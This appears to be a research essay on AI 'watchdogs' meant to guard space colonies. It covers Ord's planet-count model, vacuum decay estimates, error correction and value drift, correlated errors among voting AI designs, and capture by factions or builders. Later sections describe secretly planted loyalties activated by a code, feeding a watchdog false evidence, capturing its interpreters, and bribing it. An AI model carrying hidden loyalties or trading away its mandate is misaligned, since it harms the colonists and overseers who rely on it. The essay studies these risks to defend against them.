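In Ord's toy model, extra planets protect civilisation against local disasters but add to the risk of a disaster that destroys it everywhere. Each century, every planet has a 10% chance of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilisation everywhere. Survivors can resettle the lost planets, so local disasters end civilisation only if they strike every planet in the same century.

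With n planets, the chance of losing them all to local disasters is 0.1ⁿ, and the chance that one of them destroys the rest is about n in a million while n is small:

| Planets | All lost to local disasters | One planet destroys all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.0005% | 0.0015% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
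| 7 | 0.00001% | 0.0007% | 0.00071% |
| 1 million | Almost zero | 63% | 63% |

The risk is lowest at about six planets. After that, each new planet adds more danger than protection.

If each planet has a watchdog that cuts the far-reaching risk tenfold, as in the earlier example, the safest number of planets rises only from six to seven. Even at the target rate of 10⁻¹⁷, it rises only to 17, because each extra planet makes a complete local loss ten times less likely, so a few planets provide all the protection anyone could use. But the safest number is not necessarily the best, because at that rate 100 million planets would face a total risk of only one in a billion per century, which most people who want to settle space would gladly accept.

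Ord called the model overly simple and its figures arbitrary. He also doubted that population matters in the same way as the number of star systems. Twice as many people in a well-governed system need not mean twice the danger, because their government can restrain the most reckless of them. Two independent governments are more worrying, since either might choose not to restrain its own people.

### Whether the risks really multiply

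Michael St Jules, another commenter on Stone's post, objected that Stone was treating the risks as more independent than they are. Suppose someone picks one of two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides, and tosses it repeatedly. Civilisation ends if it ever lands tails. With the fair coin, disaster is almost certain in the end. But if there is a 75% chance that the coin has two heads, the chance of disaster never exceeds 25%, however many times it is tossed.

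Colonies are in a similar position because they share the same physics. If the laws of nature rule out triggering vacuum decay, 100 million colonies are as safe from it as one. Stone's claim that catastrophe is practically certain holds only if such acts are possible. Forethought accepts this point in a note about vacuum decay, but argues that astronomical suffering and wasteful races for resources are fairly independent from one system to another. A tenfold reduction in failures that cause such suffering would be well worth having even if many remained, because preventing each one spares its victims.

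Stone replied to St Jules that a galactic civilisation would need the coin with two heads, and asked how it could tell that coin from one that lands heads 99.9999999% of the time. Telling them apart would take about three billion heads in a row, by the 3/p rule. A long peaceful history is therefore encouraging but not conclusive. Physicists might settle the question sooner by showing that the dangerous acts are impossible.

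Binder's 25% estimate for vacuum decay combines two possible routes. The first involves the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. Binder puts the chance that this field could fall into a lower-energy state at 70%, but the overall chance that an advanced civilisation could make it do so at only about 10%. The second route depends on a future theory of quantum gravity. Here Binder gives an 80% chance that the vacuum is metastable and a 20% chance that, if it is, someone could trigger its decay, for an overall chance of 16%.

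The main obstacle on the Higgs route is getting a great many Higgs particles to converge in a single coordinated state, which Binder can find no realistic way to do. The energy required is less than a kilojoule, far less than a gram of sugar contains. Tiny black holes might also start the decay, though Binder considers this unlikely. With existing methods, making one by colliding two particles would take an accelerator nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way. If triggering decay requires a project on that scale, c is practically zero for an ordinary colony, and the risk depends on how many civilisations can control a galaxy's resources.

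Physicists disagree sharply about this. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) invited 105 researchers to take part in a survey and received 20 replies. On average, respondents put the chance that the vacuum is metastable at 45.6%. Assuming that it is, 11 of the 20 saw no chance that any technology could reliably trigger its decay, while five put the chance at 90% or more. The published average for the second question is 18.8%, although the individual answers described in the paper imply a figure above 25%. Multiplying either figure by 45.6% gives roughly 10%, less than half of Binder's estimate.

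The sceptics most often argued that if anything could trigger the decay, some natural event would already have done so, perhaps in the extreme heat of the early universe. Binder agrees that cosmic rays give strong evidence about collisions between two particles, at least up to the energies they reach. But nature has never produced the carefully arranged collisions of many particles that the Higgs route probably requires, so the survival of the universe is little evidence of whether they could trigger the decay. The sample of physicists is also small, and Stone and colleagues suspect that some gave low answers because they feared alarming headlines about particle colliders.

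Binder also questions whether one trigger would destroy everything. Because the universe is expanding, a bubble of decay can reach only a limited region. Settlers at the frontier who travel close to the speed of light could also stay ahead of bubbles that start behind them. In Binder's model, if colonisation outruns the bubbles, the share of settled galaxies that survives falls fairly slowly as the number of triggers rises, but almost none survive if the bubbles catch up with the frontier. A watchdog that prevented only some triggers could therefore still save many galaxies, but only if settlement was extremely fast.

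Lukas Finnveden doubts that self-replicating machines, another danger on Stone's list, would end an advanced civilisation, because it could watch for hostile machines and destroy them before they grew too strong. Stone's fears about rogue superintelligences and hostile aliens likewise assume that attack beats defence, which Finnveden thinks is less likely than not. If he is right, c is much smaller than a count of imaginable weapons would suggest. So is w, since a single bad watchdog would find it just as hard to conquer its neighbours. But Finnveden makes an exception for vacuum decay, which especially worries him because it could overcome any defence.

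The watchdog and the colonists are subject to the same physics, but this does not change whether the watchdog meets the break-even condition for vacuum decay. If nobody can trigger vacuum decay, the watchdog can't either, so c and w are both zero. In that case, the colonists have accepted a ruler they cannot challenge without gaining any protection.

Watchdogs can also share a design, which exposes a weakness in Forethought's target. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that their design will never cause a catastrophe, but allow a 1% chance of a flaw that gives every copy a 1 in 10 million chance of causing one each century. Over 10¹⁵ colony-centuries, the expected number of catastrophes is a million, far above the target, even though there is a 99% chance that none will ever happen.

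## Built-in flaws, copying errors and drift

A watchdog can go wrong without anyone corrupting it. Suppose its code forbids colonists to cause astronomical suffering. Its engineers might have given it a faulty test for suffering before it left, which is a built-in flaw. A cosmic ray might alter the stored rule, or the watchdog might make a mistake when copying itself for a new ship. Both are copying errors. The watchdog might also drift, which means that it comes to apply "suffering" differently after ten thousand years among new kinds of minds, even though the stored rule is intact.

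Engineers know how to make copying errors extremely rare. But the same methods copy a built-in flaw as accurately as everything else, and they do little about drift.

### Repairing copying errors by majority vote

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do any task as well as a human would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. Their argument relies partly on digital error correction, which in its simplest form is a majority vote.

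A computer stores each bit (a 0 or a 1) five times. At regular intervals it compares the five copies and resets them all to the majority's value. The vote goes wrong only if at least three copies flip between repairs. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so if each copy has a chance e of flipping, the chance of failure is about 10e³. If e is 1 in 1,000, the vote fails about once in 100 million repairs. Reducing e by a factor of ten reduces the chance of failure by a factor of about a thousand.

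Finnveden and colleagues link to a calculation for a petabyte of data, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, kept for a billion years. It assumes daily repairs and an error rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, a figure for ordinary computer memory. The table extends it to seven copies:

| Copies of each bit | Chance that a repair leaves the wrong value | Errors expected in a petabyte over a billion years |
|---|---|---|
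| 1 | e | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 3 | 3e² | 2 million |
| 5 | 10e³ | 0.0001 |
| 7 | 35e⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

With five copies, a single colony has a 1 in 10,000 chance of any error, so about 10,000 out of 100 million colonies would have one. With seven copies, the chance of an error in any of the 100 million colonies is about one in two million.

Voting protects calculations too. A computer can split a long calculation into parts, run each part on several machines, and pass on the most common answer. The number of machines needed for each part grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a trillion steps to a trillion trillion only doubles it.

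These figures assume that the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits the computer would destroy all five at once, so the colony also needs backups in different places. Suppose that accidents destroy each backup about once every three years, and that replacing it takes a day. With backups at five sites, the chance of losing all five on the same day is about 0.04% over a billion years. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times the storage, which would be hard to provide for all of a colony's data but easy for the few files that define its watchdog.

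The same arithmetic applies when one watchdog installs the next. If each launch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing an error, the latest watchdog after a chain of 1,000 launches has a 63% chance of carrying at least one. If each ship takes five separately made copies and compares them on arrival, that chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. Comparing copies also removes the variation that natural selection needs. Without this check, watchdogs with an error that made them approve more launches would be copied more often than correct ones, and could eventually become the most common kind.

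### A faithful copy of a flawed watchdog

Error correction restores whatever most of the copies contain, whether or not the engineers intended it. If the original has a flaw, all five copies have it. Even if a cosmic ray corrected one copy, error correction would restore the flaw from the other four. A 1% chance that the original is flawed is therefore still 1% after a billion years of perfect copying.

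Formation Research, which studies how undesirable arrangements could become permanent, worries about this stability. It points out that each new leader of North Korea has differed in personality, health and competence, whereas a digital ruler need not change at all. It suggests adding random noise to such an AI's neural network, restarting the AI regularly, or designing it to stop working after a time.

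Adding noise would be a poor way to fix a flawed watchdog. A random change to a complicated machine is much more likely to damage it than to repair the flaw, and Formation Research concedes that noise would probably make the AI worse at its other tasks. Its proposals are also meant for AIs of roughly human ability, and they fail if the AI can modify its own architecture. Engineers would have to find a built-in flaw before launch, or send a correction afterwards through a channel that someone might corrupt.

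### Applying old words to new cases

Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but as Finnveden and colleagues point out, it does not prevent unwelcome changes that result from running those programs correctly. A watchdog has to learn about its colony and adjust to new tricks. If its goals are stored in a separate file, it may be able to learn without altering them. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if an AI's values are too, any new experience might shift them.

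Most goals also depend on concepts whose meaning can change. Suppose the universal code tells watchdogs to protect property, and a landowner makes a thousand digital copies of herself, each of which remembers buying the land. One colony's watchdog might give all the land to the original, while another might divide it into 1,001 shares. Both watchdogs have identical copies of the rule, but its writers never considered this case, so it is hard to say which watchdog has drifted.

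Finnveden and colleagues propose storing the institution's original judges, which would be AIs or digital copies of human minds that understood its goals when it began. When a hard case came up, the institution would restart them with no memory of the intervening centuries. It could run many copies, present the evidence to each in a different order, and see whether they agreed. If the order changed the verdict, something other than the merits of the case was influencing them. The institution could also describe a more experienced AI's plans to a fresh copy, which might recognise that the plans broke a rule it wanted kept.

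For everyday work, the institution would often reset its AIs to a thoroughly tested state. AIs that needed long experience would work under supervisors that had less experience and so less opportunity to drift. The supervisors might not understand every decision, but they could veto anything that looked catastrophic.

This would probably catch many kinds of drift, but a fresh judge still has to learn about the new world before ruling on it. To decide whether a new kind of mind can suffer, it must learn a great deal about that mind, which may change how it understands suffering. Someone must also choose what to tell it. Finnveden and colleagues would let some copies advise on how to brief the others, which reduces the influence of any one briefing but does not remove it.

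Fresh copies also share the original's weaknesses. A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* imagined an AI that finds a seemingly excellent argument for changing how its civilisation pursues its goal. The argument works only because it exploits a reasoning flaw that all the civilisation's AIs have had since launch, but that no one could see until the argument appeared. Restarting the judges would not help, because each fresh copy would also be convinced.

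Distance makes it harder to keep watchdogs consistent. For complicated goals, Finnveden and colleagues tentatively favour a central interpreter that the other AIs can consult. But a watchdog around even the nearest star would wait more than eight years for a reply, so it would need to bring its own judges. Those judges would hear different cases from the judges elsewhere. If two colonies later met, they could settle any differences by a procedure fixed before departure, but many decisions could not wait until then.

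An institution that feared drift enough could refuse to think about difficult cases. It could choose an option that is definitely not catastrophic, avoid arguments that had caused trouble before, and in the extreme halt philosophy and technological progress. A cautious watchdog will usually ban an experiment if it cannot tell whether the experiment is dangerous. This protects the other colonies, but the watchdog's own colony loses more freedom with each ban.

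A watchdog has more room for error than an institution with more ambitious goals. Finnveden and colleagues note that a system for preventing the use of weapons of mass destruction need not handle every borderline case as its makers would have, as long as it stops all the egregious ones. But they conclude only that an institution could "more likely than not" eliminate nearly all internal drift, and their argument concerns AIs of about human ability. It does not show that a superintelligent watchdog would drift less than once in 10¹⁷ colony-centuries.

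### One design everywhere or a different design in each colony

Forethought recognises that a bug in identical watchdogs could endanger every colony, while a greater number of designs makes it likelier that at least one is flawed. A simple model shows when each choice is better. Let q be the chance that a design has a serious flaw. If all the colonies use one design, every watchdog is flawed with probability q. If they divide themselves equally among k designs whose flaws are independent, the chance that at least one design is flawed is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, and the chance that all of them are is qᵏ. If q is 1%:

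| Number of designs | At least one is flawed | All are flawed | Expected share of colonies with a flawed watchdog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

Suppose first that a flawed watchdog enslaves its own colony but cannot reach any others, which is plausible if star systems are easy to defend. If each design has a 1% chance of being flawed, we should expect a million of 100 million colonies to be enslaved, however many designs there are. But a single design carries a 1% chance of losing all 100 million, whereas with a hundred designs some colonies will probably be enslaved and most will almost certainly stay free. Anyone who wants civilisation to survive somewhere should therefore prefer many designs.

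A single watchdog design becomes the safer choice if one flawed watchdog would let a vacuum collapse destroy everyone. The chance of losing everything is then 1% with one design and 63% with a hundred.

Some real flaws would destroy only the colonies that the flawed design guards, and others would destroy every colony. Let q be the chance that a design is flawed, and r the chance that a flawed design leads to the destruction of every colony. With k designs, the chance of total loss is about kqr, plus the small chance qᵏ that every design is flawed. With one design, it is q, whatever r is. Ten designs are therefore safer than one only if r is below about 10%. If q and r are both 1%, the risk is about 0.1% with ten designs but only 0.03% with two or three. As with the number of planets in Ord's model, having a few designs removes most of the risk from local flaws, and adding more mainly increases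 the risk from flaws that destroy every colony.

The model keeps q the same however many designs there are. If engineers had to divide a fixed budget among ten teams, each design would probably get less scrutiny and have a higher chance of a flaw.

### Several designs in each colony

A third arrangement puts several differently designed AIs in each colony and lets them act only when a majority agrees. With five designs, a colony's watchdog fails only if at least three are flawed. If each design has a chance q of being flawed, the chance of this is about 10q³, the same formula as for five copies of a bit. When q is 1%, that is 1 in 100,000. All the colonies could use the same five designs, so variety inside each colony would not increase the number of designs that could ruin everything.

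This assumes that the majority can restrain the others, so none of the five can have a decisive advantage alone. It also assumes that their flaws are independent, which is much less plausible for designs than for bits. A common-cause failure occurs when several safeguards fail together because they share a flaw. The table compares the three arrangements, first with independent flaws, and then with one flaw in ten common to all five designs:

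| Arrangement | Some colony fails, flaws independent | Every colony fails, flaws independent | Some colony fails, one flaw in ten shared | Every colony fails, one flaw in ten shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One design everywhere | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Five designs, one in each colony | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| Five designs voting in each colony | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

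Voting inside each colony is still the best of the three, but the shared flaws make it a hundred times less safe. Using six or even sixty designs instead of five would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from flaws that every design has.

### Programs that make the same mistakes

A vote among separately written programs is very reliable only if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random cases and compared its results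 with those of a trusted program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The students made some of the same mistakes even though they attended different universities. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero as well as when it is 180 degrees. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that testing tends to remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.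 They did not blame the specification, which earlier researchers had already used and helped to correct.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small application and did not make voting useless. Some of the method's proponents criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused these critics of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

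Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It combined five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages in 69 attempts, 48 of which passed the acceptance tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

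Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times. But if the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed only about 0.3 times in a million. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made, but not those that several programs shared.

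*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve language models. Letting five programs vote raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five programs, voting gave only 24% of the expected improvement. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

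The programs' failures overlapped even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. This is a problem for watchdogs because their most important decisions would concern rare and extreme events. The designs might agree on everything routine and then all make the same mistake in a crisis.

Testing cannot confirm independence at very low failure rates, so builders would have to assume it. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli judged the arguments for that assumption too weak.

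### Better models share more of their errors

Language models are the closest existing equivalent to a set of AIs designed by different builders. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, since one wrong answer is often more plausible than the rest. But models from the same company shared more errors than other models did, and accurate models shared more errors even when their makers and architectures differed.

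Accurate models can look similar just because they are usually right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore devised a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

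A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they agree completely. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and the researchers had not established what did. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy.

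More recent models show the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on judging which of two responses was better. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always erred together. On average, two of them erred on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

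Hossain and colleagues convert such a correlation, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For three judges with a correlation of 0.56, this is about 1.4. It never exceeds 1/ρ, so even a thousand judges this similar would be equivalent to fewer than 1.8 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between small models' errors in numerical estimates, which makes thirty estimates equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. The formula measures how much averaging reduces random error and does not directly predict a vote's result. But in Hossain and colleagues' test the vote did little better, with the majority right on 93.3% of pairs, while three independent judges of the same accuracy would have reached about 98%.

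Weaker models made more varied mistakes. Adding five of them to six leading models made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. On the same 400 pairs, however, the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three leading models voting alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group did better. Whether variety is worth having therefore depends on how much it reduces accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

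Figures for pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails. Suppose three programs face four equally likely inputs, A, B, C and D. The first fails on A and B, the second on A and C, and the third on A and D. Each pair fails together on one input in four, as it would if the failures were independent, yet all three fail on A. If the third program failed on B and C instead, each pair would still fail together on one input in four, but the three would never all fail at once.

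Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found such an excess in practice. All 67 models, from 21 providers, got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong (5.2%), about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 17 problems, but having several watchdogs in a colony is supposed to prevent this kind of universal failure.

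Human experts also make correlated mistakes, though the correlation appears to be weaker. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older AI models, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

None of these experiments measured flaws in an AI's goals, and nobody knows whether such flaws would be more or less alike than wrong answers. Watchdog builders could also seek variety more deliberately than today's companies, which train their models on much of the same text. Knight and Leveson observed that hardware engineers do not rely on chance to make their designs different. They look for ways several parts could fail together and change the designs to prevent it. Watchdog builders could do the same for every shared flaw they knew about, but not for one that a builder had secretly planted in all the designs.

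The watchdogs would all enforce the same universal code, however different their designs. If the code omits a way of destroying the universe, or defines suffering so narrowly that some minds do not count, all five will let the catastrophe happen, even if each is perfectly built.

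## Capture by local factions or by the builders

An engineer might give a watchdog a faulty definition of suffering by accident, but one who wanted to rule other people's colonies could plant a flaw on purpose, choosing one that no test was likely to find. This would be a form of capture. Capturing a watchdog is worth a great deal of effort because whoever controls the strongest power in a star system controls the system. A local faction could gain one colony this way, while the builders could gain every colony that uses their design.

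### Loyalties planted before launch

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied how a few people could use advanced AI to seize power. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* summarises the dangers they found. AI systems might be loyal to an individual leader instead of an institution, or have secret loyalties that nobody can detect. A small group might also have exclusive access to AI that excels at strategy, cyberwarfare or weapons development.

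If a watchdog were openly loyal to one leader, the other parties could refuse to let the ship leave. A secret loyalty is worse because they would approve the launch without knowing about it. The watchdog might do its job well for centuries and then change sides when it received a signal, such as a code known only to its builder. A code of 128 random bits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. Testers who tried a million of them every second for a billion years would have about one chance in 10¹⁶ of finding the right one.

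The builder might die before using the watchdog's hidden loyalty, so a loyalty meant to last would have to favour something more durable than a person, such as a family, a company or a digital copy of the builder. The heirs would then have to prove who they were, and a thief who stole the code they used to do so might gain control of the colony. The error correction that protects the watchdog's goals would also protect the hidden loyalty, and each new ship would carry a copy.

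A constant loyalty to one faction might show in the watchdog's decisions. If it ruled for one family in 20 out of 20 evenly balanced disputes, the odds against this happening by chance would be about a million to one. A loyalty activated only by a signal would leave no such trace beforehand, so inspectors would have to examine how the engineers made the watchdog. Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes this kind of access. The major powers would agree on a document setting out the AI's duties, then see enough of its training to confirm that the engineers had followed the document and added no back door. Neyman isn't sure that this is realistic, but thinks the powers could reasonably hope for something about half as good. That may be enough for a treaty on Earth, where the powers can keep watching one another afterwards, but it is much less reassuring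 for a watchdog that will leave Earth permanently.

Forethought recommends robust testing, rules that make AI refuse to help with coups, and security strict enough to limit even senior executives' access. A watchdog's security would also have to cover the AIs that helped build it. If one of those AIs had a secret loyalty, it could plant the same loyalty in the watchdog without a human engineer's help.

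### Controlling what the watchdog sees

A faction can also use a watchdog without changing the watchdog's goals. The watchdog enforces the universal code based on the information it receives, so a faction that controls its sensors or the records it audits can control whom it punishes.

The faction could deceive the watchdog to hide a forbidden weapon, for example by building it in a factory that appears to make fertiliser. But framing a rival may be more useful. If the watchdog sees convincing evidence that the rival is preparing to trigger vacuum decay, it will destroy the rival's laboratories in good faith. Weaker evidence would be enough if the watchdog bans any experiment it cannot show to be safe, because the faction would then only have to create doubt about the safety of the rival's work.

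Such a deception might show up when independent measurements disagree. A factory eventually gives off as heat nearly all the energy it uses. If its owners report using one gigawatt and an infrared telescope measures three, two gigawatts are unaccounted for. This check works only if the faction doesn't also control the telescope, so the watchdog would need to build and maintain its own instruments. A superintelligence would probably be hard to fool for long. The danger is greatest when the colony is so large that the watchdog relies on other people's reports for much of what it knows, or when the faction has its own very capable AI to prepare the evidence.

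### Controlling who interprets the mandate

Any mandate will contain ambiguities, and somebody has to resolve them. In a proposal for Earth, Neyman suggests that a group of humans, AIs or humans with AI assistance interpret the AI's mandate as courts interpret statutes. The proposal leaves open who would appoint them. A colony could not wait for rulings from another star, so its interpreters would have to be local, and a local faction could capture them.

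Suppose the interpreters are nine judges, and the colony's government replaces one of them every two years. A faction that wins control of the government and keeps it will have chosen five of the nine within ten years. It can then obtain rulings that its opponents' newspapers count as preparation for a catastrophe, or that its own weapons do not. The watchdog obeys these rulings because it is loyal to its mandate, which tells it to. The faction gains an enforcer that nobody can accuse of disobedience. (Forging the judges' orders is a different kind of attack.)

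Neyman also considers letting the AI resolve ambiguities itself, by simulating what a chosen panel would agree on or by working out a fair bargain between the world's powers "in proportion to how much power they have". A simulated panel cannot take bribes, but a faction could still try to influence who is on it. The second method would make capture easier over time, because a faction that gained power would also gain a larger say in what the rules meant, which it could use to gain more power.

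Capture of the judges leaves better evidence than a secret loyalty does, because judges usually have to give reasons for their rulings. Critics can look for rulings that changed soon after a new appointment. They can also take an old case, swap the names of the parties, and ask the judges or copies of them to decide it again. If the same party still wins after the swap, the judges favour that party. But a critic who discovers this has nobody to appeal to, since the watchdog will go on enforcing the rulings.

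### Controlling its supplies

A watchdog needs energy, raw materials and spare parts. Neyman is undecided about where these should come from, but suggests that the founding powers could supply them early on and that the AI might later earn its own by trading ethically in the world economy.

A faction that provides a watchdog's supplies can threaten to withhold them. Suppose a watchdog needs 60 units of power to keep its advantage and receives 25 from each of four suppliers. It can lose one supplier and keep its advantage, but losing two would leave it with only 50 units. With ten suppliers providing ten units each, five would have to act together to bring it below 60. Many small suppliers therefore make blackmail harder, unless one owner secretly controls several of them.

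The watchdog's suppliers would probably want leniency more than control, such as fewer inspections or a generous reading of the rules for their own factories. The watchdog's records would then show audits of its suppliers becoming rarer, perhaps after a series of convenient breakdowns.

Letting the watchdog take whatever it needs is the simplest protection against blackmail, but it also puts the watchdog beyond the colonists' control, because rationing its supplies is one of the few ways they could limit its power. If the watchdog trades for its supplies instead, it has a use for money, and a faction can try to bribe it.

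### Buying the watchdog's silence

Economists have studied this kind of bargain since 1986, when Jean Tirole published a model of a three-level organisation. A principal sets the rules, an agent does the work, and a supervisor reports on the agent. The agent can pay the supervisor to hide information from the principal. In 1991 Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont applied the model to firms that capture their regulators. The 2014 Nobel Prize committee explained the result in its background paper on Tirole's work.

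Let R be the agent's gain if the supervisor hides the evidence, and s the principal's reward for revealing it. As in Strulovici's chain of monitors, the reward has to beat the largest bribe on offer. The agent will pay up to R, so the supervisor stays honest only if

s > R.

Suppose a government is buying a power station. An efficient firm can build it for 60 and an inefficient one for 100. The government can't tell which kind it is dealing with, so it pays 100, and an efficient firm keeps 40 as profit. Now the government hires an inspector who sometimes finds proof that the firm is efficient, in which case the government pays only 60. The firm will offer the inspector up to 40 to hide the proof, so the reward for revealing it must be more than 40. But if the government offers 41, it pays 101 in total, more than it would have paid without an inspector. It would have to recover the money,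 for instance by lowering the inspector's ordinary salary.

The government does better if bribes are hard to pay. The committee uses "bribe" for any favour, such as the offer of a lucrative job. Suppose the inspector values such favours at only half their cost to the firm. The largest bribe is then worth 20 to the inspector, a reward of 21 is enough, and the government saves 19. More generally, if the inspector values a bribe at a share k of its cost to the firm, the condition becomes s > kR. The principal can raise s, lower k by making bribery harder, or reduce R. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the government reduces R by reimbursing part of the firm's costs. This leaves an efficient firm with less profit to protect but also gives it less reason to cut costs.

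Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add an earlier bargain, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to look, so there is never any evidence to hide. A colony watchdog that hid its findings would have a record of inspecting the faction's factories and reporting nothing, while one that had agreed not to look would have no record of inspecting them.

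The condition is very hard to meet when a faction stands to gain a whole colony. If control of the colony is worth 1,000 to the faction, it would pay nearly 1,000 for the watchdog's silence, and the reward for honesty would have to exceed the value of the colony. Other colonies could perhaps raise this much together, but a watchdog 100 light-years away would wait at least 200 years between sending its report and receiving the reward, while the faction can pay immediately. If the watchdog discounted future payments at 3% a year, the reward would have to be about 370 times the bribe. A very patient AI might not mind the wait. But the model also assumes that the supervisor can hide proof and cannot forge it, and a distant principal who sees only what the watchdog transmits may not be able to rely on this.

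If the watchdog has no use for pay, k is zero and ordinary bribery fails. This is an advantage of an AI over a human inspector, and probably the best reason to give a watchdog no property and no private ambitions. But a faction might offer something that helps the watchdog carry out its mandate. It could promise to install sensors in every factory in the colony if the watchdog ignores the faction's plan to abolish elections. A watchdog that cares only about preventing far-reaching catastrophes would see this as a good deal. It might even report the agreement openly, as an improvement in safety.

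Tirole has also studied public-spirited officials. According to the Nobel Prize committee, a selfish official needs tight control or strong incentives, whereas a public-spirited one should ideally have a free hand. The public often doesn't know which kind it has. In a model by Tirole and Eric Maskin, the public leaves decisions to experts for limited terms if it can judge the results fairly quickly. Colonists could not judge a watchdog this way, because a century of peace would be consistent with almost any motive.

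### Favouritism among colonial governors

Britain's Colonial Office had a version of this problem. *The Agency Problem of Empire* looks at how the office tried to restrain governors who were far away and slow to reach. The office could dismiss a bad governor, but it depended on that same governor for most of the information it would need to decide.

In *The Costs of Patronage* (2017), the economist Guo Xu measured the effects of social ties between British colonial governors and the Secretary of State for the Colonies, who appointed governors at will until 1930. The data cover 456 governors in 70 colonies from 1854 to 1966, and come partly from 3,905 volumes of colonial statistics that Xu digitised. Xu counted a governor as connected to the minister if they shared ancestors, belonged to the same group (such as the aristocracy), or had attended the same elite school or university.

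Xu followed the same governors as ministers came and went, rather than comparing connected governors with unconnected ones, because the two groups may differ in ability. A minister lasted about three years on average and a governor's posting was meant to last six, so a governor could gain or lose a connection without doing anything.

The same governor earned about 10% more while connected than at other times. Salaries were fixed for each colony, so the increase came from promotion to better-paid colonies, which were also larger and closer to London. Yet governors raised about 4% less revenue each year in the same colony while connected. They also granted more exemptions from trade taxes and invested less. Newspapers reported more unrest under connected governors, who were also less likely to receive public honours.

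In 1930 a reform placed appointments under an independent board, and the gaps in promotion and performance between favoured officials and others disappeared. Xu's *The Costs of Patronage* (2018) reports this pattern and concludes that patronage gave favoured officials less reason to perform well.

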